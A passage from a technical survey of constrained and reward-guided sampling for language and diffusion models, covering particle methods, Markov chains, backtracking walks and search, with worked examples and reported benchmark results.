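where the user tunes ω between 0 and 1. The hidden Markov model can also supply the potential, so that SMC drops prefixes with a poor chance of success.

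On 1,000 function-calling problems in JSON, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct called the right function with the right arguments 69.7% of the time using masked proposals and 16 particles. With hidden Markov proposals, it did so 70.5% of the time using four particles and 71.6% using 16.

The results on 500 SQL problems show why the weights matter:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
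| Masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking that accounts for the length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov proposal | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

The hidden Markov proposal was the least accurate with one particle, because nothing corrected its errors, and the most accurate with four. With eight, it led the simpler length-aware mask by only 0.1 points.

Needing fewer particles doesn't necessarily save time. In the function-calling test, the largest hidden Markov model took 17.3 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.8 for masking. The smallest took 5.3 milliseconds and was about as accurate with 16 particles. Drawing two million texts to fit a hidden Markov model took two GPU hours, and fitting it took up to three more.

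### Diffusion models

SMC works the same way for diffusion models, with noisy or partly masked states as the particles. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Feynman–Kac steering, after a class of probability models that reweight random paths. The target is the soft version of conditioning, which *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) writes with a penalty, as in exp(−βV(x)). The factors applied to a particle's weight over the whole run must multiply to this expression.

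One choice compares the estimated violation before and after each step from z to z′:

exp(−β · [V(x̂(z′)) − V(x̂(z))]),

where x̂ is the network's prediction of the clean sample. If the sampler counts the starting estimate as zero, the intermediate terms cancel and the product is exp(−βV(x)). At β = 5, a particle whose estimated violation falls from 1.2 to 0.7 gains a factor of about 12. It loses this factor again if the violation returns. The sampler only runs the check and never differentiates it, so V can be a black box, and the method also works for masked diffusion models.

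Checking the predicted clean sample is a poor substitute for h when the check returns only yes or no. In the earlier Gaussian example, feasible values are above 2, but the prediction passes only if the noisy value z is above 4. Dropping every particle whose prediction fails would remove about 94% of the noisy states that occur under the target. As in guidance, sampled completions or a trained network can give better estimates, and Singhal and colleagues describe both. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) find in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that the error from scoring the predicted sample grows with the strength of the reward, so stricter constraints make the problem worse.

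With graded scores, even a few particles can greatly increase the share of samples that have a rare property. Singhal and colleagues steered a masked diffusion model for text towards toxic outputs to study rare failures. Only 0.3% of the model's outputs were toxic without steering, and steering with eight particles raised the share to 64.7%. Eight independent draws would include a toxic text only about 2% of the time. The steering used a classifier's score, which could rank the particles before any of them was toxic.

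The benefit was smaller when ordinary draws were often good. For the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1, a measure of how well images match their prompts rose from 0.510 to 0.617 with the best of four independent images, and to 0.629 with four steered particles. Both methods returned the highest-scoring image, so the experiment measures how well they optimize the score, not how closely their samples follow the soft target.

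*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) generates each output separately instead of resampling across particles. At each step, the sampler draws M candidates for the next state, scores them with an estimate of future reward, and continues from one of them. In principle it chooses a candidate with probability proportional to its exponentiated score, but in the experiments it always took the highest-scoring of 10 or 20 candidates.

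In the two-branch example, with ten candidates for the first token and exact values of h, choosing in proportion to h gives A 39% of the time, and always taking the candidate with the highest h gives A 35%. With 100 candidates, the proportional rule gives A 10% of the time, close to the target's 9%, while the greedy rule almost never gives A. More candidates therefore bring the proportional rule closer to the target, but they push the greedy rule toward always choosing the token with the highest h.

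The method worked well as an optimizer with non-differentiable chemistry programs. It lowered the median synthetic accessibility score of the molecules from about 4.1 to 1.7, compared with 2.5 for keeping the best of many free draws and 2.9 for SMC. With a docking program, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, it raised the median score for one protein from 7.2 to 11.4, compared with 6.9 for SMC. Li and colleagues argue that SMC's guarantees hold mainly when there are many particles, while large diffusion models often leave enough memory for only a few.

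The diffusion model can also represent the constraint itself. Kong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models as Constrained Samplers for Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, consider design problems where nobody can write down the constraints, but a diffusion model has learned what real designs look like. They multiply the learned distribution by a factor that favours designs that score well on the objective. If the objective isn't differentiable, they sample from this product by repeated importance sampling, with the diffusion model as the proposal.

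Particles can follow approximate guidance as well, provided the weights account for it. Suppose guidance shifts each denoising step in the direction g. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models*, multiply the weight by the ratio of the base model's density at the new state to the guided density. If the step has length Δ and adds noise σ√Δ · ξ, and guidance adds σ²Δ · g, this ratio is

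exp(−σ√Δ · g·ξ − ½σ²Δ‖g‖²).

The sampler already has the guidance g and the random noise ξ, so the correction takes almost no computation. Earlier corrections also required derivatives of the reward. The guidance can come from a differentiable surrogate while the weights use scores from the real check, so errors in the surrogate don't change the limiting distribution.

### Collapse and lost variety

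Every resampling step makes the particles more closely related. If the effective sample size is 12, two particles drawn in the next resampling step have a 1/12 chance of being copies of the same parent. Two particles share an ancestor 35% of the time after five such steps, and 99% of the time after 50. Particles that share an ancestor have the same beginning, though they may differ in their recent tokens or fine details. Kim, Shin and colleagues report that SMC for image models tends to collapse to nearly identical pictures.

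Users who need many different outputs, such as test files for a database, should therefore not treat the N particles of one run as N independent samples. Taking one output from each of several runs gives independent samples, but each sample then requires a full run. Some choices of potential also make the collapse worse. Singhal and colleagues obtained better-matching images when they scored each particle on the highest reward it had reached so far, but the surviving particles were less varied than when they used the difference in reward between steps.

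Lew and colleagues reduce duplication by resampling without replacement. Their sampler makes several copies of each particle, extends the copies independently, then selects N different ones and adjusts their weights to keep Ẑ unbiased.

*VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the randomness of resampling. With 100 particles, standard (multinomial) resampling makes 100 independent draws, so a particle that should receive 50 copies on average receives a number with a standard deviation of 5. Systematic resampling divides a line into one segment per particle, each as long as the particle's expected number of copies. It then places 100 points one unit apart, starting from a random offset, and copies each particle once for every point on its segment. The number of copies is always within one of its expected value, and if all the weights are equal, every particle survives.

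Shekhar and colleagues tested their method on generating images of a requested class, where the target is a conditional distribution. They measured the distance between generated and target images using features from a neural network. On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, this distance was 0.241 with Feynman–Kac steering and 0.132 with their method, and a diversity score rose from 0.517 to 0.541. A tree-search method reached a distance of 0.180 and was up to 66 times slower. To produce a single good image from a text prompt, they use a deliberately biased variant that gives all the extra copies to the best particle.

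Frequent resampling can also limit accuracy. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) constructs a one-dimensional example in which SMC resamples after each of n steps. With N particles and up to N steps, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the target is proportional to n/N, so twice as many steps require twice as many particles for the same accuracy. The proof assumes multinomial resampling at every step, and it doesn't show that the error grows as fast when the sampler resamples rarely or uses systematic resampling.

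Their alternative generates each path independently. At every step, it draws one noise vector, forms one candidate by adding the noise and another by subtracting it, and picks between them in proportion to their estimated values, h. If log h has a slope of 2.2 and the noise is 0.1, the upper candidate is about 1.55 times as valuable as the lower one, so the sampler picks it 61% of the time. The average move is then about 0.022, which is the noise variance of 0.01 times the slope. This gives the effect of gradient guidance without computing a derivative.

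The two values also provide a weight for the finished path. The sampler then generates other complete paths and decides whether each one replaces the current path by using the ratio of the two paths' weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks quickly as the number of these decisions grows, at a rate that doesn't get worse with more denoising steps. The theory requires the value estimates and the final reward to be strictly positive, so it can cover a soft penalty but not a hard yes/no check.

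## Markov chains and backtracking

Particle methods drop unpromising partial outputs and copy the others. A Markov chain sampler instead keeps revising a single output, and the distribution of that output approaches the conditional target.

Most such samplers use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From the current output x, the sampler draws a candidate y from a proposal q(y | x) and moves to y with probability

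a(x, y) = min{1, [p_C(y) · q(x | y)] / [p_C(x) · q(y | x)]}.

If the sampler rejects the proposal, it keeps x. For feasible outputs, p_C(x) = p(x) / Z, so Z cancels from the acceptance ratio and the sampler only needs to compute p and q.

To see why this works, suppose x already follows the target. The probability of being at x and moving to y is

p_C(x) · q(y | x) · a(x, y) = min{p_C(x) · q(y | x), p_C(y) · q(x | y)},

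which stays the same if x and y swap places. Moves from x to y are therefore as common as moves from y to x, and a step leaves the target distribution unchanged. If the chain can also get from any feasible output to any other, and doesn't cycle in a fixed rhythm, it converges to the target from any starting point.

### Cutting an output and regenerating the rest

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply this algorithm to language models with a grammar. Their chain starts from a locally masked output. In each step, the sampler keeps the tokens before some position in the current output, generates a new ending with local masking, and accepts or rejects the result. For example, it might keep 010 from the binary string 01001 and propose 01011111.

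Masking keeps every candidate feasible, and the acceptance rule corrects the bias that masking introduces. For a cut position that is equally likely in both outputs, the ratio in the rule reduces to

(product of m over the new ending) / (product of m over the old ending),

where m is again the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. The chain therefore tends to leave outputs that contain improbable forced tokens.

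The paper compares three ways of choosing the cut. Uniform gives every position the same chance. Priority favours positions where the model is uncertain, choosing each with probability proportional to the perplexity of its next-token distribution. Perplexity is 1 when the next token is certain and 4 when four tokens are equally likely. Restart always cuts at the beginning, so each candidate is a fresh masked output.

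If a cut at the beginning always has positive probability, the total variation distance from the target never increases and tends to zero. The proof gives no convergence rate. It also assumes that masked generation completes every output, which a length limit can prevent.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran chains of up to ten steps with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the benchmark tasks from the ASAp experiments. After ten steps, KL divergence from the base model was lower than with masking by an average factor of 5.1 for Restart, 2.4 for Priority and 2.1 for Uniform.

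They also used the chains to write test files for a fuzzer, which ran for one hour on 100 files from each method. The table shows the share of SQLite's code branches that the fuzzer reached, averaged over five runs. With files from masking alone, the fuzzer reached 28.3%.

| Steps | Uniform | Priority | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 32.7% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 33.7% | 32.4% |

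ASAp stayed below 30%, and a tool that generates random strings from the grammar without a language model reached 25.0%. For an XML parser, Priority raised coverage from 10.7% with masking to 12.8%. The comparison didn't give each method equal computation, since a ten-step Restart chain generates eleven masked files for each one it returns. Although the differences were small, Restart had the best fidelity of the three chains (the lowest KL divergence) but the lowest coverage. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority may be better at producing variants of the same file, which is useful for fuzzing.

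### How long the chain takes

In the two-branch example, Restart proposes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The forced endings give the two outputs importance weights of 0.01 and 0.9. The chain therefore accepts every move from A to B, but only 0.01/0.9 of the proposed moves from B to A. In each step it goes from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.9 · 0.01/0.9 = 0.01. After k steps, the probability of A is

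0.09 + 0.81 · 0.89^k.

Choosing the cut point uniformly is slower. If the cut is equally likely to fall before the first token, before the ending or after the ending, only a third of the steps can change the branch.

| Steps | A with Restart | A with Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 34% | 65% |
| 20 | 17% | 47% |
| 40 | 10% | 27% |
| Target | 9% | 9% |

Each step gives a feasible output, but even Restart takes about 40 steps to reach the correct proportions. Rejection sampling is exact and needs about ten draws here. The example may also explain why Restart did best on KL divergence, because most cuts in the other two chains come too late to undo an early choice.

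For Restart, a short calculation gives the missing rate. Let w_max be the largest importance weight of any feasible output. From any x, the chain moves to y with probability at least p_C(y) · Z / w_max, so each step amounts to a fresh draw from the target with probability at least Z / w_max. The total variation distance after k steps is then at most

(1 − Z / w_max)^k.

In the two-branch example this is 0.89^k. Since w_max is never above 1, the distance is also at most (1 − Z)^k, which is the chance that k attempts at rejection sampling all fail. For the SQLite files, where Z is about 0.004, this weaker bound is still 0.96 after ten steps. The chain may be much closer to the target than this bound guarantees.

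It is hard to tell reliably from the chain when to stop. Every sample is feasible from the start, so feasibility doesn't show convergence. Neither does a high acceptance rate. In the two-branch example, the chain has a 35% chance of never leaving A in ten steps, and it accepts every proposal during that time. Running several chains reveals the problem only if they reach different regions. Sun and Meel note that Markov chain samplers for constrained text generally lack a guarantee of reaching a given accuracy in polynomial time.

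### Moving between distant regions

Much of the recent evidence on these chains comes from power sampling, which has no constraint. Its target is proportional to p(x)^α with α above 1, which favours outputs already likely under the base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), by Karan and Du, samples from this target with the same cut-and-regenerate steps. According to the paper, the number of steps needed can grow exponentially after a poor start, so its method extends the output in stages and runs a chain at each length.

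Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, study why uniform cuts are slow. In a mathematical proof, the choice between induction and contradiction might come near the beginning, and the rest of the proof carries it out. If the choice is at token 10 of 1,000, about 1% of uniform cuts can change it. Their sampler is more likely to cut where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just risen. When they regenerated solutions from such positions, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions with little or no rise.

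In a simplified model where all solutions are about equally likely, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of steps their chain needs is proportional to the number of real decisions. With uniform cuts, it is proportional to the output's length divided by the position of the first decision. On the MATH500 benchmark, the new cuts raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4% to 71.9%. The Priority rule is similar, but entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not whether a choice affects feasibility. In the two-branch example, the first token matters most but has low entropy.

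Better cuts don't help if the chain rejects nearly all its proposals. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) ran power-sampling chains for 400 steps and found that the chains stagnated as α grew, behaving like a search that accepts only more probable outputs. The log-probabilities of successive candidates differed by tens of nats, and a drop of 20 nats is accepted with a probability of about one in 500 million. Constrained chains can face similar gaps. If m averages 0.9 over one 200-token ending and 0.8 over another, their log-weights differ by about 24 nats.

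A chain that makes small edits can also get stuck. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) considers a sampler that redraws one token at a time. If every edit that leaves a region lowers the model's score by at least Δ, the chance of leaving in one step is at most the vocabulary size times exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. With 50,000 tokens, Δ = 20 and τ = 1, this is about 0.0001. A hard constraint can make escape impossible. If two binary digits must differ, changing either digit of 01 breaks the constraint, so a chain that changes one digit at a time never reaches 10.

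One remedy is parallel tempering, in which several chains with flatter and sharper targets run side by side and sometimes swap their outputs. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, use it for power sampling and report higher accuracy than a single chain on mathematics, coding and science questions. The idea carries over to the soft version of conditioning. If a chain with penalty strength β₁ holds x₁ and one with a larger β₂ holds x₂, they swap with probability

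min{1, exp[(β₂ − β₁) · (V(x₂) − V(x₁))]}.

The swap itself needs no new check, and it always happens when the chain with the weaker penalty has found the smaller violation.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found a bias in earlier code. The code regenerated an output only up to its current length, so outputs could become shorter but never longer. In a two-token example, the faulty chain's distance from its target tends to 1/2, while a chain that always regenerates up to the full length limit converges to it.

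Markov chains are also slow, because each step must finish before the next begins. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), power sampling with a Markov chain took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary generation on four models.

### How errors in the completion probability accumulate

In practice a sampler has only an estimate ĥ of the completion probability h, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in ĥ can build up over a long output.

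Take again the model that picks letters uniformly from a, b and c, with c forbidden. With r letters left, every valid prefix has h = (2/3)^r. Suppose ĥ is correct for prefixes ending in b but too high by a factor of 1 + ε for those ending in a. Using ĥ in the exact rule then gives a the probability

(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1 this is 52.4%. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 for outputs of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000, although no estimate is off by more than 10%.

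The errors accumulate because the sampler rescales the probabilities at every step. With the exact h, the rescaling factors cancel because h(s) is the average of h(sv). The estimates in CARS also have this property by construction, but estimates from a network trained to predict h usually don't.

An estimate may also detect a bad token one step late, after the sampler has chosen it. The sampler can use this information only if it can backtrack.

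### Adding and erasing tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), which generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting. The walk moves on the tree of all prefixes, starting from the empty one. In each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks one of these moves from the current prefix s, with probability proportional to the weight:

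- erase the last token, with weight ĥ(s);
- add a token v, with weight p(v | s) · ĥ(sv).

The empty prefix has nothing to erase, and a complete output can't grow.

Multiplying every weight at s by p(s), the base model's probability of that prefix, gives the move between s and sv the weight p(sv) · ĥ(sv) in both directions. So in the long run, the walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its moves. A complete output x has only one move, with weight p(x) · ĥ(x). If the sampler uses the real check for complete outputs, ĥ(x) is 1 or 0, and the walk visits them in exactly the target proportions. Errors in ĥ for shorter prefixes affect only the sampler's speed.

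Suppose ĥ(A) is 0.02 instead of 0.01 in the two-branch example, while ĥ(B) is correct. Without backtracking, 17% of outputs start with A. Under VGB, erasing A has weight 0.02 and adding the feasible ending has weight 0.01, so the walk erases A in two-thirds of its moves from A. From B, erasing and adding the ending have equal weight. The complete outputs starting with A and B have long-run weights of 0.009 and 0.09, so 9% of complete outputs start with A, which is the correct share.

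The main theorem assumes an exact check on finished outputs and an ĥ that is within a factor of 1 + ε of h for every prefix. For outputs of H tokens, the walk runs for a number of steps of order

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. It then stands on a complete output with probability at least 1 / (8(1 + ε)H), and given that it does, its distribution is within total variation distance δ of the target. If it stops on an unfinished prefix, the sampler starts again, which brings the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete outputs reduces this to about H². The quadratic cost arises because, with accurate estimates, adding and erasing are about equally likely, so the walk wanders instead of heading for the end.

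The assumption on ĥ is strong. In the two-branch example, local masking in effect sets ĥ(A) to 1, which is 100 times too high and makes (1 + ε)⁴ equal to 100 million. A second theorem requires the errors to be small only on average over the target. The sampler then takes about H⁵ steps, and the theorem guarantees only that it doesn't make typical target outputs far too rare. Training ĥ on samples from the base model tends to make it accurate on average over the base model, which is not enough. When feasible outputs are rare, ĥ can be very accurate on that average and still be useless among the feasible outputs.

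### Experiments with VGB

To save time, the implementation stops at the first complete output, unlike the algorithm in the theorem. In the two-branch example with ĥ(A) = 0.02, stopping early returns A 12% of the time, compared with 17% without backtracking and the correct 9%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the results, so the experiments test a heuristic related to VGB rather than the guarantee.

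On the three-letter task with a learned ĥ, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than forward sampling, and its advantage grew with output length. Another task used groups of four or five bits. The last bit of each group is 1 if the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s, and it must be 0, so the second-to-last bit determines whether the group is valid. The network learned to recognize a wrong choice there much sooner than it learned to avoid one. At that stage of training, forward sampling got each group right only about half the time and rarely got eight in a row. VGB took less time to find a valid output, even counting its extra steps.

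They also trained a language model on correctly nested strings of round and square brackets, in which 80% of the brackets were square, and had it complete a prefix that contained only round brackets. Each sampler drew 3,000 completions. There was no exact check at the end, so completions could fail the constraint.

| Sampler | Average steps | Valid outputs | Distinct valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
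| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward sampling with ĥ | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of eight candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Choosing the best candidate at each token gave the highest accuracy but little variety, while VGB kept both high.

A further test on 12 beginnings added the exact check and compared where the opening brackets fell. The average error was 0.25 with VGB and 0.39 with forward sampling, but adding momentum removed most of this advantage. Rejection sampling, which is exact, took about 600 steps per output, compared with about 420 for VGB. VGB's saving was therefore modest, and it does not count the computation needed to train ĥ.

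For Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than forward sampling, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods performed about equally on the types of object and the number of distinct test cases.

In 2026, Golowich, Chen and colleagues, in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that Sequential Monte Carlo can also tolerate errors in ĥ. With N particles, the total variation distance from the target is at most

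H · √(C · (D + 1) / N),

where C is the largest factor by which one token can raise h, and D measures the error in ĥ. The particles advance in parallel, so a run takes about H rounds, while VGB needs at least about H² steps in sequence. But the bound can require very many particles. In the two-branch example C is 100, because the feasible ending raises h from 0.01 to 1, and even with a perfect ĥ the bound asks for 40,000 particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

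Golowich and colleagues also found that ĥ's accuracy predicted the sampling error in controlled tests but did not predict success on mathematics problems, where less accurate estimates often gave more correct answers.

### What the chains need from the check

The chain of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues needs a prefix check for the masking and a model that can compute p(x). If the user can only test finished outputs, the sampler can instead generate the new ending with the unconstrained base model and accept it if the full output passes. The probabilities p and q then cancel in the acceptance ratio, and a correction is needed only if the cut is not equally likely in both outputs. This version needs one feasible output to start from. It accepts a new ending with probability about h(s), where s is the part it keeps. Late cuts therefore often succeed but change little, while a cut at the beginning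 succeeds with probability Z.

VGB needs an estimate for every prefix, but a prefix check can provide a crude one. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for 32-token sentences without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 unconstrained attempts. They set ĥ(s) to α^r for valid prefixes with r tokens left, and to zero for the others. When the walk moves, it then erases the last token with probability

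α / (α + m(s)).

At α = 0.5, this is about one-third when nearly all next tokens are allowed and 98% when m is 0.01. Under masking, the model wrote "hamburgars" to avoid the forbidden letter. VGB can erase such a word before completing it. For values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, a larger model assigned higher probability to VGB's sentences than to masked ones, and GPT-4o-mini more often judged VGB's sentences more coherent in pairwise comparisons.

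## Searching for low-violation samples

Search methods use violation scores to choose or edit candidates, but do not correct for how this changes the distribution of outputs. Metropolis–Hastings makes this correction by comparing the probabilities of moving in both directions, and particle methods make it by weighting each particle according to how it was produced. Without a correction, the outputs of search may not follow the conditional target distribution. However, search can find feasible outputs that the base model would take far too long to produce.

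### What a graded score is worth

Finding the only feasible string of 20 bits takes about 524,288 yes/no checks on average. If each check instead returns V, the number of wrong bits, 21 checks are enough. The program checks any starting string, then flips each bit in turn, keeping the flip if V falls and undoing it if V rises. A search that tries all 20 flips before making the best one needs about 200 checks, because a random string has about ten wrong bits and fixing each one takes 20 checks.

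This works because correcting a wrong bit lowers V whatever the other bits are. Under a yes/no check, however, every infeasible string has V = 1, so no flip lowers V and the search stops immediately unless the starting string is one flip from the answer. A region where V is constant is called a plateau.

A search guided by a graded score can also get stuck at an infeasible output that every single edit makes worse. In Sudoku, for example, a solved grid contains each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and 3×3 box, and V can count the duplicates in these 27 units. If two digits that share both a row and a box are swapped in a solved grid, that row and box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a duplicate, so V = 2. Changing any one cell then creates a duplicate in its row and another in its box, and removes at most one duplicate from its column, so V rises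 to at least 3. A search that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements therefore stays at V = 2, even though changing two cells would solve the grid.

Starting again from another candidate may avoid the trap. A complete solver avoids it altogether, because it backtracks until it finds a solution or has ruled out every option. *DiBS* (2026) puts a diffusion model inside a complete Sudoku solver, where the model only ranks the values to try. A bad prediction slows the solver but can't make it miss the solution. However, the solver needs the rules, which a black-box check doesn't provide.

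### Keeping the best of N samples

Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base model and returns the one with the best score. If the score is V and the sampler breaks ties at random, best-of-N is rejection sampling limited to N attempts, so its feasible outputs follow the conditional target.

Best-of-N becomes biased when the score also ranks feasible outputs, for example by how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. A common formula for the KL divergence of the returned output from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.84 nats for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) states that the true divergence can be very different. With a yes/no score, for instance, the true divergence cannot exceed −log Z, which is 2.31 nats in the two-branch example, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

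A random choice can correct the bias. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks each draw with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. The KL divergence from the corresponding soft target is then at most

log(1 + c² / N),

where c is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. For a yes/no check in the two-branch example with penalty strength β = 5, the bound is 0.59 nats for ten draws and 0.08 for a hundred. Ordinary best-of-N is the limit in which the choice always goes to the highest score.

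Best-of-N can only return samples that the base model produces. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) tested it with N = 16. It raised the share of molecules in the base model's top 5% for drug-likeness from 3.2% to 41.0%, almost exactly the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. But when the task was to write a one-sentence story without the letter "e", it raised the success rate only from 0.0% to 0.1%.

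### Searching along the denoising path

A diffusion sampler can also select among samples during generation, so that it drops unpromising ones early. *Training-Free Guidance Beyond Differentiability* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) presents one such method, TreeG, which keeps A partly denoised samples. At each step, TreeG proposes K next states for each sample, scores all A · K of them, and continues with the best A. If K = 1, selection happens only at the end, and the method reduces to best-of-N.

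TreeG has two gradient-free ways to make and score proposals. TreeG-SC draws several next states from the base model, predicts a clean sample from each and checks those predictions. TreeG-SD makes several versions of the predicted clean sample, checks them and moves towards the best. With one path and 16 proposals, TreeG-SC needs 17 network runs per step and TreeG-SD needs one. Both run at least 16 checks per step. TreeG-SD worked better for continuous diffusion and TreeG-SC for discrete models.

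In a music test, pieces had to match a target note density, which a non-differentiable program measured. TreeG-SD reduced the average error from 2.49 without guidance to 0.14, and the pieces' similarity to real music hardly changed (0.832 against 0.830). For molecules meant to have five rings, TreeG-SC reduced the average error from 2.03 rings to 0.12 with only two proposals per step, but the share of outputs that were valid and distinct fell from 12.2% to 6.8%.

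For a fixed product A · K, performance was best when A and K were both moderate. A search with many paths and no branching never uses intermediate scores, while one with a single path and many branches depends entirely on early predictions, which may be poor.

Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, found that in a simple two-dimensional model the clean predictions were essentially random at high noise. Their method therefore learns from finished samples. It stores noisy states in a tree and repeats four operations:

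1. Walk down the tree, choosing each branch at random with probability proportional to its exponentiated value.
2. Add a new branch drawn from the base model.
3. Complete the sample and score it.
4. Use the score to update the value of every state on the path.

The value of a state is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score below it, so repeated runs improve the early choices. If the scores are bounded, the samples converge to the soft target as the number of runs grows. The proof doesn't cover hard constraints, because they would need a score of minus infinity for infeasible outputs.

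Jain and colleagues also use the tree for search, taking the branch with the highest value at every step. Like other greedy rules, this one never chooses A in the two-branch example once the tree has accurate values and enough branches.

The sampling version came closest to the correct distribution when generating CIFAR-10 photographs of a chosen class, with a distance of 0.195 against 0.241 for the best alternative. In a separate test, the search version generated pictures of animals with high aesthetic scores. A particle method reached higher scores, but it did so by visibly distorting its pictures. Jain and colleagues suggest that averaging over a branch protects against this, because a high-scoring picture that the base model would almost never generate adds little to the average.

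### What repair does to the distribution

Editing changes the proportions of feasible outputs even when it always succeeds. Suppose a model writes three independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.3, and only 000 and 111 are feasible. The model writes 000 with probability 0.343 and 111 with probability 0.027, so under the conditional target 111 has probability

0.027 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.073.

Now suppose a program changes each infeasible string to the nearest feasible one. Strings with two or three 1s become 111, which gives it a probability of

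3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

All outputs are feasible, but 111 is about three times as common as it should be. The strings 110, 101 and 011 are together seven times as likely as 111, and repair changes them all to 111.

Drawing several candidates before the repair reduces the bias. If any of the M draws is feasible, the program returns one of the feasible draws at random. Otherwise, it repairs one of the failures.

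| Draws M | Probability of 111 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 7.5% |
| Target | 7.3% |

This remedy depends on drawing feasible outputs regularly. If they are so rare that nearly every result comes from repair, the editing rule largely determines the distribution.

### How SearchDiff works

SearchDiff, the method of Ta and colleagues, combines candidate selection and repair inside a masked diffusion model. It starts with every position masked and repeats these steps:

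1. Run the network once to get token probabilities for each position.
2. Draw M complete sequences from these probabilities, leaving tokens that are already in place unchanged, and keep the sequence with the lowest V.
3. Try changing one token at a time, make the change that lowers V most, and repeat until no change helps or a set number of rounds is over.
4. Unmask some positions at random, using the tokens of the improved sequence, and leave the others masked.

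SearchDiff passes only complete sequences to the check, so the check never has to handle masks. With 32 steps and a linear schedule, each masked position has a 1/32 chance of being filled in the first step, 1/31 in the second, and so on until the last step, which fills every position still masked. SearchDiff therefore discards most of the first improved sequence, and the network makes new predictions from the few tokens that remain.

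The final output can still be infeasible because the search stops at plateaus and traps. Each round can also require many checks. For example, a 110-letter transfer RNA sequence with a four-letter alphabet has 330 possible single-letter changes, and the program may have to predict how each changed sequence folds.

### Molecules, peptides and transfer RNA

Ta and colleagues generated 1,024 sequences per run and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how many outputs met all the constraints, were new compared with the training data and didn't repeat within the run.

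| Task | Base model | TreeG-SC | SearchDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules with synthetic accessibility at most 4 | 119.2 | 150.2 | 470.2 |
| Molecules with synthetic accessibility at most 3 and drug-likeness at least 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 560.6 |
| Peptides | 530.8 | 867.2 | 1,024 |
| Transfer RNA | 25.4 | 25.8 | 719.0 |

Every peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that SearchDiff generated met the requirements for length, electric charge and share of water-repelling parts. A few separate changes can bring a peptide closer to meeting each requirement, much as correcting separate bits does in the 20-bit string.

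Transfer RNA carries amino acids to where a cell assembles proteins, and its function depends on how it folds. Most failures came from a group of constraints on the folded shape. Under these constraints, a change at one position can require a matching change at a distant one, which makes the sequence harder to repair one letter at a time. SearchDiff's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 105.

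In the first molecule task, the search also used drug-likeness to choose between molecules with the same accessibility violation, and average drug-likeness rose from 0.48 to 0.73. When Ta and colleagues made drug-likeness the only goal, the average reached 0.77. That search produced 497.6 valid, new and distinct molecules, compared with 397.8 from the base model. The best guided diffusion model reached 0.62 and produced only 64 such molecules.

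Maximizing a score may reduce variety. With the accessibility limit at 3, SearchDiff found 391.8 distinct molecules within the limit when it also maximized drug-likeness, and 682.8 when drug-likeness only had to reach 0.6. A likely reason is that maximization leads many runs to the same few molecules. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the two experiments may have differed in other settings.

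An ablation, which switches parts of the method on and off, separates the effects of selection and editing. It uses the first molecule task.

| Local edits | Candidates M | Molecules meeting the limit | Average drug-likeness |
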